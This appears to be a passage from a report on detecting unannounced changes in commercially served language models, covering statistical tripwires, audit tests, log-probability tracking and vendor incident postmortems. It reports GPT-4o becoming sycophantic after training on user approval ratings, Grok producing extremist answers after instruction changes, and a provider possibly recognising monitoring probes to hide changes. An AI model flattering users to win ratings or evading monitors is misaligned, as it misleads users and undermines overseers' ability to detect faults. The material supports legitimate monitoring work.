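Repetition seems to be part of the problem. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues analyzed more than 1.2 million on-screen reminders to 112 clinicians. Each additional reminder per patient visit was associated with a 30% lower chance that the clinician would accept any given reminder. Each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient was associated with a further 10% drop. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. A monitoring team could therefore keep one open alarm for each suspected fault instead of sending a new message every day.

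A chatbot team would see far fewer alarms than a nurse does, and it is unclear whether two false alarms a week would slow the team down as much. Tornado warnings may be a closer comparison, because each place receives only a few. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared US regions from 1986 to 2004. In regions where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more, other things being equal.

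False alarms can also weaken a tripwire. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to a public collection of security alert rules. When a rule produces too many false alarms, its maintainers add an exclusion, which stops the rule from raising an alert in certain circumstances. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Each exclusion may have been sensible when added, but nobody had the job of reviewing it later. A company that exempts a period such as a promotion week from its violation limit should give the exemption an end date.

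### Matching the response to the evidence

A false alarm costs the chatbot company $50,000 only because the company responds by replacing the model. Suppose an engineer first reruns the probe set and has the grader re-score the human-labeled examples, at a cost of $2,000. The formula then gives a best ARL of about 62 days instead of 1,540, and the company can lower the CUSUM limit from 16 to 7. After a rise to 1.5%, the alarm comes in about three days instead of six. Even if the engineer needs another day to confirm the fault, the company avoids two days of harm. The lower limit produces about seven false alarms a year, more than half of the team's budget of 12.

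The company could also restrict the chatbot before it has confirmed a fault, for example by turning off one feature or sending risky conversations to staff. If a needless restriction costs $10,000, the formula puts the limit at about 12. One chart can then have three limits. An engineer investigates at 7, and the company restricts the chatbot at 12 and rolls back to the older model at 16. If the investigation finds that only the users or the grader changed, the company should not roll back, however high the sum is. Feng and colleagues similarly recommend that hospitals look for the root cause first and then decide with the developer, clinicians, technical staff and statisticians whether a correction is necessary.

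There is little evidence on how well graded alarms work. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), a review, reports that tiered alerts were feasible in single-site studies. The grades lose their meaning if too many alarms move to the upper levels. The monitors that Drew and colleagues studied had four levels, from a silent text message to a continual triple beep. The hospital had changed five kinds of heart-rhythm alarm from the manufacturer's silent setting to an audible one.

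Without automatic action, a fault that starts on a Friday evening could run until Monday, at $15,000 a day, before a person responds. Software also does not respond more slowly after a run of false alarms, and an automatic rule prevents a manager from explaining away an inconvenient result. However, an automatic rollback takes effect before anyone has found the cause, and the older model may lack a recent security fix or no longer be available from the vendor. Users who learned about the rule could trigger it deliberately. A false alarm can also cause a real fault, as when automatic resets sent some forecasts out of control in Han and colleagues' experiment.

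Automatic action is therefore easiest to justify when it causes little disruption and can be reversed, such as pausing the release of a new version that only a few users have received. For the chatbot, the restriction at 12 could take effect automatically if nobody answers the alarm within four hours, but a person would still have to approve the rollback at 16.

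## Tests and field monitoring for unannounced model changes

The previous section's cost calculation used a rate of 0.86 model changes a year, which comes from a field study of commercial language models. The study was affordable only because researchers had found very cheap ways to test whether a model has changed.

Earlier work relied on benchmark questions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions across eight tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%. Chen and colleagues argued that language models need continuous monitoring.

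Many readers took these results as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an article in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argued that they had confused behavior with capability. The first version of the paper had tested only prime numbers. When the newsletter's writers tried composite numbers, the March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", so both seemed to be guessing. Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and the figures above include them. The two findings are compatible because the newsletter had left out composites with a factor below 30, which are the easy ones. The fall in working code occurred because the June version put formatting marks around its programs. Once the researchers removed them, the share of programs that passed the tests rose from 52% in March to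 70% in June.

A company whose software ran GPT-4's code directly would have needed an alarm about the code, since nine programs in ten now failed. For a company that stripped the formatting first, the alarm would have been false, because the code had improved. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, James Zou, one of the paper's authors, said it was "very difficult to say" whether the models were getting better or worse in general.

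The study also compared two versions that OpenAI offered under separate names, so it did not detect a silent update. But it ran each version twice to measure how much the answers varied without a model change, which is necessary for interpreting a difference between dates. Later tests made this check formal. On an opinion survey, GPT-3.5's answers differed between March and June on 27% of questions. Running the March version twice changed only 2.8% of answers, and running the June version twice changed 7.0%.

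### Comparing the text of the answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the question as a comparison of two samples. The user sends requests through an API, the interface by which one company's software uses another company's model. The test has four steps:

1. Choose about 25 prompts that resemble the intended use.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from a trusted reference and ten from the API.
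3. Measure the distance between the two sets of answers.
4. Calculate how often chance alone would produce so large a distance, and reject the API if the probability is below a chosen level, such as 5%.

Testers can use a copy of an open-weight model running on their own computers as the reference, since anyone can download the model. For a closed model, they have to use answers collected earlier from the same API.

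To measure the distance, Gao and colleagues line up two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token. They then calculate

distance = similarity within the reference set + similarity within the API set − 2 × similarity between the sets.

If two reference answers match at 20% of positions on average, two API answers also match at 20%, and a reference answer matches an API answer at 15%, the distance is 0.20 + 0.20 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.10. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. One way to test whether chance could explain the distance is to pool the answers, repeatedly split them at random into two new sets, and count how often the distance is at least as large.

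In simulations with answers of 50 tokens, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical alteration in about three trials out of four. The alterations included quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save money) and watermarking. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic. It detected further training on code more than half the time, even though the prompts were Wikipedia passages. A company that monitors only its own topic may therefore still detect an update aimed at something else.

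In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models, counting each model at each provider as one endpoint. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of the weights Meta had published. One of Perplexity's endpoints differed from the original about as much as another company's model would have. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed any optimization that alters the output. An audit cost between $0.14 and $0.93 at the most expensive endpoint, depending on the prompts, while all three audits together cost less than $0.02 at the cheapest.

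These prices suit an occasional audit better than a tripwire. A company that ran the test every day at the 5% level would get a false alarm about every 20 days, so it would need a stricter level, which requires more answers. The distance is also a poor guide to harm. On a set of programming problems, it explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two endpoints. In several cases the distance was large but the accuracy was almost the same, often because both endpoints failed most of the problems in different ways.

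A pass on this test is weaker evidence than a failure. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. One service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both failed on mathematics and science questions. The paper warns that a pass would not certify that a service faithfully provides the model it claims to, because the test covers only the prompts the tester sent.

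### Auditing one behavior with a tolerance

The chatbot company may not care whether the wording of its answers has changed, as long as the answers don't break rules more often than before. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that compares scores for a single behavior instead of the text. Each prompt goes to both the old model and the new one, and an automatic grader scores each answer between 0 and 1. A hypothetical bettor then wagers that the two sets of scores differ, and the test raises an alarm when the bettor's wealth reaches 20 times the starting amount. As with any e-process, this threshold keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%.

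The bettor does not need to know in advance how the scores will differ. A small neural network studies the scores seen so far and learns a function, φ, that tends to be higher for the old model's scores than for the new model's. After each new pair, the wealth changes by the factor

(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / e^ε.

The divisor e^ε reduces the payoff of every bet, and ε sets the tolerance. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest average gap that any allowed φ could find between their scores. If that distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never larger than e^ε, so the bettor cannot expect to profit however long the audit continues. When ε is zero, any change in the distribution of scores exceeds the tolerance.

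In their main experiment, Richter and colleagues trained away the safety behavior of three open models, saving ten versions of each along the way. They gave the models prompts that tend to provoke offensive text and scored the answers with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier. With the tolerance for change set to zero, the audit detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs, each using up to 2,000 prompts. It needed fewer prompts to detect more heavily altered versions. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

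The evidence on false alarms is limited because each rate comes from only 24 runs. One altered version of Llama 3, compared with itself, gave a false alarm in two of the 24 runs (8%). In the experiments with a tolerance, two settings gave three false alarms each. A test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would give three or more in 24 runs about 12% of the time, so these results are consistent with the guarantee, but 24 runs are too few to confirm it to within a few percentage points. The comparison with a standard method, repeated Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, has the same limitation. Those tests gave two false alarms in 24 runs on each of two models and none on the third, while the audit gave one on one model and none on the other two. The mathematical proof is a stronger reason to prefer the audit than these counts.

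Choosing the tolerance is harder than running the test because ε has no natural unit, such as violations per thousand conversations. Richter and colleagues set it by comparison with changes they considered acceptable. Altering Llama 3's sampling settings, which control how randomly it picks words, moved its toxicity scores by 0.0038, which they used as a strict tolerance. A version that someone had trained to refuse less was at a distance of 0.076 from the original, which they used as the loosest tolerance. They then trained Llama 3 on five sets of unrelated tasks, such as translation and turning code into text. All five versions became more toxic, and one was further from the original than the model trained to refuse less. The audit detected all five every time at the strict tolerance but usually did not flag them at the loosest settings.

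A tolerance chosen this way can be far too generous. In a second experiment, Richter and colleagues wanted an alarm only if translation quality changed by more than it does when examples are added to the prompt. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, this gave a tolerance of 0.0072, and the audit detected a switch to a better translation model within about 100 prompts in nearly every run. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the same method gave 0.0604, more than eight times as much. A switch to another translation model then raised no alarm within 600 prompts, although the average quality score rose by more than half, from 0.079 to 0.123. The chatbot company could avoid this by first finding which ε corresponds to a rise in violations from 1% to 1.5% on its own prompts.

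The audit also flags improvements, because the distribution of scores changes when a model becomes less toxic. It needs a grader for each behavior it tests, and nobody has a reliable one for some behaviors, such as deception. The audit would probably miss a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Richter and colleagues therefore suggest using it to decide when a full evaluation is worth running.

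### Tracking log-probabilities

Even a few hundred prompts are too many to send every hour to every model a company uses. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that DailyBench, which tested five models on benchmark questions four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The paper's method sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in return.

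The method works because some APIs return token probabilities along with the text. Before a language model writes each token, it gives every possible token a probability, and the API may report the logarithms of the highest 5 to 20. These numbers depend on nearly all of the model's weights, so even slight further training tends to change them. They also vary a little when the model is unchanged, as in Usama and Qadir's tests, because batching affects the rounding.

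To allow for this noise, Chauvin and colleagues collect several responses at each of two times and average each token's log-probability. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the averages:

S = (1/n) × Σ |average before − average after|,

where the sum runs over all n tokens that appeared in the lists. Suppose three tokens appeared. The first went from −1.2 to −1.5, which means that its probability fell from 30% to 22%, and the other two moved by 0.1 and 0.2. S is then (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2)/3 = 0.2. As in model equality testing, random reshuffling of the responses shows how large S would be by chance.

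Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained some versions for a further 1 to 512 steps, deleted a fraction of the weights in others, and added random noise to the remaining versions. The table compares log-probability tracking with model equality testing and with 100 algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark. AUC here is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one.

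| Method | What it compares | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of the first token | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | Accuracy on each question | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Text of 50-token answers | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap widely, so the experiment does not show that log-probabilities are more accurate than algebra questions overall. But log-probability tracking costs less by a factor of more than 2,000. It was also better at detecting the smallest changes, including a single step of ordinary further training. All three methods performed poorly on changes made with LoRA, a form of training that uses fewer computing resources and changes the weights much less.

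The yearly costs assume one sample of each prompt per hour at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The experiment compared two sets of ten samples, so at that rate a user would need about ten hours after a change to collect a full new set. To get results sooner, a user could take all ten samples at once every hour, which would still cost less than $2 a year.

The limited availability of log-probabilities is a bigger obstacle. Of 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, only 164 (23%) returned them. Providers can also withdraw log-probabilities or make them more expensive. For example, on September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

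A one-letter prompt also cannot reveal every model change. If a vendor loosened a filter that acts only on risky requests, the reply to "x" would stay the same while the chatbot's violation rate rose. A vendor that sends easy and difficult requests to different models could replace the model for difficult requests without affecting the test. Chauvin and colleagues add that a provider could recognize the monitoring requests and keep returning the old answers, although customers might well find out.

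### How often served models change

The low cost allowed Chauvin and colleagues to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. They did not monitor every endpoint for the whole period, so they added up the monitoring time for each, which came to 42.8 endpoint-years. That is 37/42.8, or 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year.

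| Provider | Changes per endpoint-year | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0.0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Four others | 0.7 | 3 | 4.6 | 17 |

Rates vary widely between vendors, so a company should start from its own vendor's record if it can. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which many companies can serve in their own way. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. This is good evidence that they are more stable, but not that they never change, because a true rate of 0.4 changes a year would still result in none over 6.9 endpoint-years about 6% of the time. If the chatbot company's vendor had 2.2 changes a year instead of 0.86, the best average time between false alarms would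 fall from about 1,540 days to about 600, but the CUSUM limit would fall only from 16 to about 14.

How far the rate can be trusted depends on the alarm rule. Each hour, Chauvin and colleagues calculated S from the latest 24 responses and the 24 before them. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the listed tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average.

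The researchers had good reason to set the limit as high as twelve standard deviations. A normally distributed quantity would almost never reach that level by chance, but S is not normally distributed, and its successive values share most of their data. The same kind of overlap invalidated the false-alarm guarantee in Han and colleagues' forecasting experiment. There were also many checks. The 42.8 endpoint-years contain about 375,000 hours, so a rule with one false alarm per 10,000 hourly checks would have produced about 37 alarms without any real change. However, the researchers had no list of true changes with which to choose the limit or estimate its error rate.

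Without the list, the count could be too low or too high. The field monitor required S to exceed 1.0 in order to exclude small shifts, so it was much less sensitive than the laboratory test, which could detect one training step. It may also have missed brief faults, because a change that lasted three hours would fill only an eighth of a 24-hour window. But some suspected changes were trivial or counted twice. At one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits up text. Two changes appeared at both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model.

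Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about the earlier detections. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius would not share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. A monitor's owner could better estimate the error rate by running an open model on private servers, changing it on known dates, and applying the same rule. Chauvin and colleagues also suggest trying a CUSUM, which might detect smaller shifts at the same false-alarm rate.

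### Prompts on the edge between two answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for endpoints that do not return log-probabilities. It uses *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. The method sets the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses among tokens, to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely one. An ordinary prompt then gets the same answer every time, even after a small change to the model. With a border input, rounding noise decides between the two tokens, so the answer can vary, and a tiny change to the model is enough to make one of them appear every time.

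The researchers proved that this difference becomes absolute as the temperature approaches zero. The signal in an ordinary prompt, relative to its noise, shrinks to nothing, while the signal in a tied prompt grows without limit for almost every possible change to the weights. In practice, the method works as follows:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keep five that produced more than one answer.
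2. Send each of the five another 50 times to learn how often each answer appears.
3. At every later check, send each of the five three times and compare the answers with the earlier shares.

On an extended version of the same benchmark, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.2 a year. The closest competing method that used only the text of the answers, a version of model equality testing at temperature zero, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. The search found at least one border input at 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. Each model has its own border inputs, so the search has to start again whenever the model changes.

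In a field trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the answers stayed close to the original shares for at least four days and then far from them for at least another four. Eight endpoints met this rule. One detection has outside confirmation, unlike any of the 37 in the earlier study. According to its public changelog, the provider Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters on January 29. Because the provider listed this change publicly, a change that a monitor detects is not necessarily a silent update.

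Eight changes in 23 days is a rate of about 2.4 per endpoint-year, nearly three times the earlier figure. The difference suggests that 0.86 is an uncertain estimate rather than an upper limit. It does not show that changes have become more common, because the two studies used different endpoints and different limits, and the second covered little more than three endpoint-years. The rule is also better suited to research than to a tripwire, because the chatbot company would have four extra days of violations while it waited to be sure that a change had lasted.

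### Pinned versions and aliases

A company can avoid some of these changes by *pinning*, which means requesting a fixed version of a model, or snapshot. Vendors often offer the same model under two kinds of name. A dated or numbered name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, refers to one snapshot. An *alias*, such as gpt-5, refers to whichever version the vendor currently recommends, so a company that uses one accepts updates at times it does not choose. For example, DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat for at least 19 months while repeatedly changing the model it referred to.

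In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined how well vendors support pinning and outside checks. Their Silent Updates Scorecard, from August 2026, covers nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21.

| Property | Vendors out of nine |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names | 9 |
| Published safety measurements | 7 |
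| A documented version that customers can pin | 5 |
| A published list of the version behind each alias | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1 |
| Terms of service that allow outside benchmarking | 3 |
| A way for outsiders to check that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 |

The last row matters most for anyone who relies on a vendor's safety report. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not identify the dated version that produced them. Only Anthropic names the exact version, and even then some of its dangerous-capability results are the highest among several internal versions. A customer still has to take the vendor's word that the API serves the version in the report. A stronger link is possible. The host Replicate labels each deployment with a hash, a code calculated from the content, which changes if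 the content does.

One person scored all nine vendors, and a co-author then checked the evidence behind each score. No second person scored the vendors independently, so individual entries could be wrong. The scorecard also measures what vendors document publicly, not how often they change their models, so a vendor with poor documentation may still serve a stable model.

Providers' terms of service are a practical problem for monitoring. Cohere's terms explicitly forbid benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI place restrictions on using their services to build competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could extend to benchmarking. They note that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access in July 2025 under such a clause, and that press reports mentioned benchmarking as one of the reasons. A retailer that checks its own chatbot is a much less likely target, but it would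 be sensible to get permission for monitoring written into the contract.

Pinning prevents the most common cause of change, the vendor pointing an alias to a different version. In the log-probability study, for example, OpenAI's dated version gpt-4o-2024-08-06 showed no change between June and December 2025. But the filters, hardware or numerical precision may still change under the same version name. Pinned versions also expire. AI as Normal Technology's article on GPT-4 criticized OpenAI for keeping them for only a few months. When a pinned version expires, the company using it has to move to a new one, but it can compare the two beforehand.

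### From a detected change to a harmful one

A test that detects any change in a model cannot determine whether the change is harmful. It could raise the same alarm after a security fix, a new graphics card or a fault that doubles the violation rate. More sensitive tests also raise more alarms for changes that no user would notice. The size of the test statistic does not show whether a change is harmful either, since a large shift in the reply to the prompt "x" may have no effect on how the chatbot treats a customer.

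The cheap test can still trigger a more expensive one, which is how Chauvin and colleagues propose using log-probability tracking. Suppose the chatbot company sets the limit to give one false alarm a month. Together with 0.86 real changes a year, that makes about 13 alarms a year. After each alarm, software sends a probe set of 2,000 prompts to the model and grades the answers. If 10% of these prompts normally produce violations, the usual count is 200, with a standard deviation of at most 13.4. A rise of a quarter, to 250, is at least 3.7 standard deviations and would be clear the same evening.

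The 13 triggered runs use about 26,000 prompts a year. Sending 500 probes every night, as in the earlier example, uses 182,500 and gives a less precise result each time. The company should also keep some scheduled runs, because the test that triggers the other runs would miss some changes, such as a filter that acts only on risky requests. Running the 500 probes weekly adds another 26,000 prompts a year, which keeps the total below a third of the nightly program's.

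An alarm from the cheap test also lowers the live violation count at which the company should suspect a harmful change. If one model change in five is harmful, the odds against a harmful change are about 2,100 to 1 on an ordinary day. On a day with an alarm, they fall to about 74 to 1, even though most of the test's alarms are false. To conclude that a rise to 1.5% is at least 10% probable, the company would normally need to see 26 marked conversations in a day's live sample, but after an alarm it would need only 18.

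If the probes find nothing wrong, the company can reset the change-detection test to the new version so that it stops flagging the same change. The baseline for violations should stay the same so that a series of small declines remains visible.

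## Incidents in which vendors' own checks missed a change

Since 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each had to explain model changes that their own checks missed. Vendors can check a change more thoroughly than their customers can, because they know about it in advance and can compare the new version with the old one on real traffic.

### GPT-4o and the missing metric

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from usage data and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began rolling back to the old version, which took about 24 hours.

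OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release. Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. No release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI later said it had made "the wrong call" in trusting the users' reactions over the testers' doubts.

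The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because its metrics included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training reward based on the same ratings. A model trained on these ratings will tend to score well on them whether or not its answers have improved. A tripwire set to trigger when approval fell would have missed the change for the same reason.

A probe set could have caught the sycophancy before release. The prompts would come from imaginary users who state a mistaken belief or propose a reckless plan, and a grader would mark the answers that go along with them. If the normal rate of such answers were 10%, a single run of 500 probes would clearly show a rise to 15%. Someone has to anticipate sycophancy to write these probes, and OpenAI's staff had already discussed the risk. The company's published guidelines for its models also discouraged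 the behavior. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process.

The testers' unease is harder to turn into a tripwire. A company could decide in advance to stop a release if, say, three of 20 testers object. OpenAI now promises to block releases on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. But it does not say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the previous year. If some testers disliked all of them, their objection to this one was weak evidence of a problem.

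### Faults that averages hid

Anthropic's own account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), attributes the faults that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025 to the systems that serve them, not to new training. On August 5, Anthropic's software began sending 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. A routine change to load balancing on August 29 increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4.

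Two more faults began in late August. A wrong setting on one type of chip occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code, until Anthropic reversed it on September 2. A change to how the models choose tokens exposed a compiler bug that sometimes discarded the most probable token. Anthropic reversed that change on September 4 for one model and on September 12 for another.

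Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics had not shown the decline that users were reporting. The company had also relied on spot checks by engineers and on releasing changes to small "canary" groups first. It concluded that it had depended too much on noisy evaluations, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and completes the task. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

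An overall average can hide such a fault. Suppose Claude normally completes 80% of graded tasks, but only 60% on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests are affected, the overall rate falls by 0.16 percentage points, and Anthropic would have to grade about 560,000 requests for that drop to equal three standard deviations. With 16% affected, about 1,400 requests would be enough. If Anthropic charted each group of servers separately, it would need only 36 requests from the faulty group.

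Anthropic's main remedy is to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. At the original misrouting rate of 0.8%, only about four of 500 probes would have reached the wrong servers, so the results also need to be separated by server. Customers of Amazon's Bedrock service had even less to detect, since misrouting there peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, or about two in a daily sample of 1,000.

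The other two faults left more specific traces. Software can count how often answers to English prompts contain Thai or Chinese characters, across all traffic and without anyone reading a conversation. Requests for translations would keep the baseline above zero, but it should be low and steady. Anthropic has added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. For the compiler bug, the limit could be a single error, because the most probable token should never disappear. The test would have to run under realistic conditions, since the bug's appearance depended on how many requests were processed together and whether debugging tools were in use. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes commenter Mike Hearn, who criticized the apparent lack of automated tests for individual pieces of code and the plan to rely even more on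 evaluations.

User complaints were the most useful signal. Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), credits them with helping to isolate the bugs. In early August, however, engineers could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the jump with that day's load-balancing change. A CUSUM of complaints per thousand users could have helped engineers date the rise and trace it to that change.

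Users complained about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after a new model launched in September 2025, although neither staff use nor the main product metrics showed a problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that a week-long investigation found several small causes instead of one large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and repeatedly summarizing long conversations reduced accuracy. A bug also made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. A new feedback tool helped the investigation by linking each complaint to the hardware that had served the user.

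The investigation still missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch, an outside developer, writes that a release on October 1 removed settings that some users' programs needed to find fast mathematical libraries, which made one of his test calculations run 11 times slower. OpenAI was monitoring response times closely, but they had improved overall. Fitch reported the cause in January 2026, and OpenAI credited him in the release notes for the fix. A test that ran the same calculation inside and outside Codex could have caught the difference on any affected type of computer.

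An average can also make a change look too mild to pursue. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the rise did not seem especially alarming at the time. Months later, OpenAI found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. The cause was a training reward that favored metaphors about creatures, and the habit had spread to responses outside that personality. By the time OpenAI identified the reward, it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit.

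A company could catch changes that nobody would have set a tripwire for in advance, such as more frequent use of "goblin," by comparing the frequency of every common word between model versions. With thousands of words to compare, it would need a high threshold for alerts to avoid constant false alarms. It would also need to specify how to respond to an alert. OpenAI measured a large rise in "goblin" but had no rule requiring anyone to find the cause.

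### Changes around the model

A company can change a chatbot's behavior within minutes by editing its system prompt. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone edited the prompt for Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Grok then raised claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Users posted examples, and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the answers stopped within a few hours. xAI said the edit was unauthorized and had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had blamed an employee's unapproved edit for another incident that February.

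xAI promised stricter reviews, public system prompts and, as IT-Online reports, a round-the-clock team to handle bad answers that automated systems miss. Less than two months later, on the night of July 7, a code update added outdated instructions to Grok's input. They told it not to be afraid of offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. Grok produced antisemitic answers and praised Hitler. xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), says that the update was live for 16 hours. The remedies from May had concentrated on employees editing the prompt, whereas these instructions arrived through other code.

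xAI's statements name no metric that it was watching in either incident. The simplest tripwire here needs no statistics. Software can calculate a hash of the instructions that accompany each request and raise an alarm if nobody has approved that version. The check has to cover the final text after all the code has contributed to it, leaving out parts that vary by design, such as the date and the user's post. The person making a change must also be unable to approve it alone.

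Frequent probes would provide a second check. Suppose xAI sent Grok 50 ordinary questions every 15 minutes and flagged any answer that introduced an unrelated political topic. If only a tenth of answers had this fault, each batch would have a 99.5% chance of containing at least one faulty answer. Detecting the July fault would have required different probes, because Grok was partly echoing extremist posts in the same thread.

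Slow detection caused only part of the delay in July. xAI noticed the bad answers on the morning of July 8, but the 16 hours did not end until about 3 p.m., so Grok kept running for at least three more hours. A rule agreed in advance, such as pausing public replies after one confirmed case, would have shortened that period. Replacing the instructions may not have fixed the whole problem. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes Musk as saying that he had spent hours trying to correct Grok through its system prompt, but that the underlying model was also at fault.

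In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three more changes outside the model's weights, this time in its coding tool. None affected the API, so log-probability or text-comparison tests run there by customers would not have detected them.

Anthropic made the first change on March 4, lowering the model's default reasoning effort because long pauses made the program seem frozen. Its tests had already shown that this would make answers much faster but slightly reduce intelligence. Users disliked the tradeoff, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. A tripwire on quality would have added nothing to what Anthropic already knew, unless the company had decided beforehand how much quality it was willing to lose.

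The second change, on March 26, was meant to delete old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug instead deleted it at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by staff. Unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on April 10. The bug also prevented the system from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes made some users reach their usage limits sooner. Tracking how often resumed sessions failed to reuse stored text might therefore have revealed the bug without any grading of answers.

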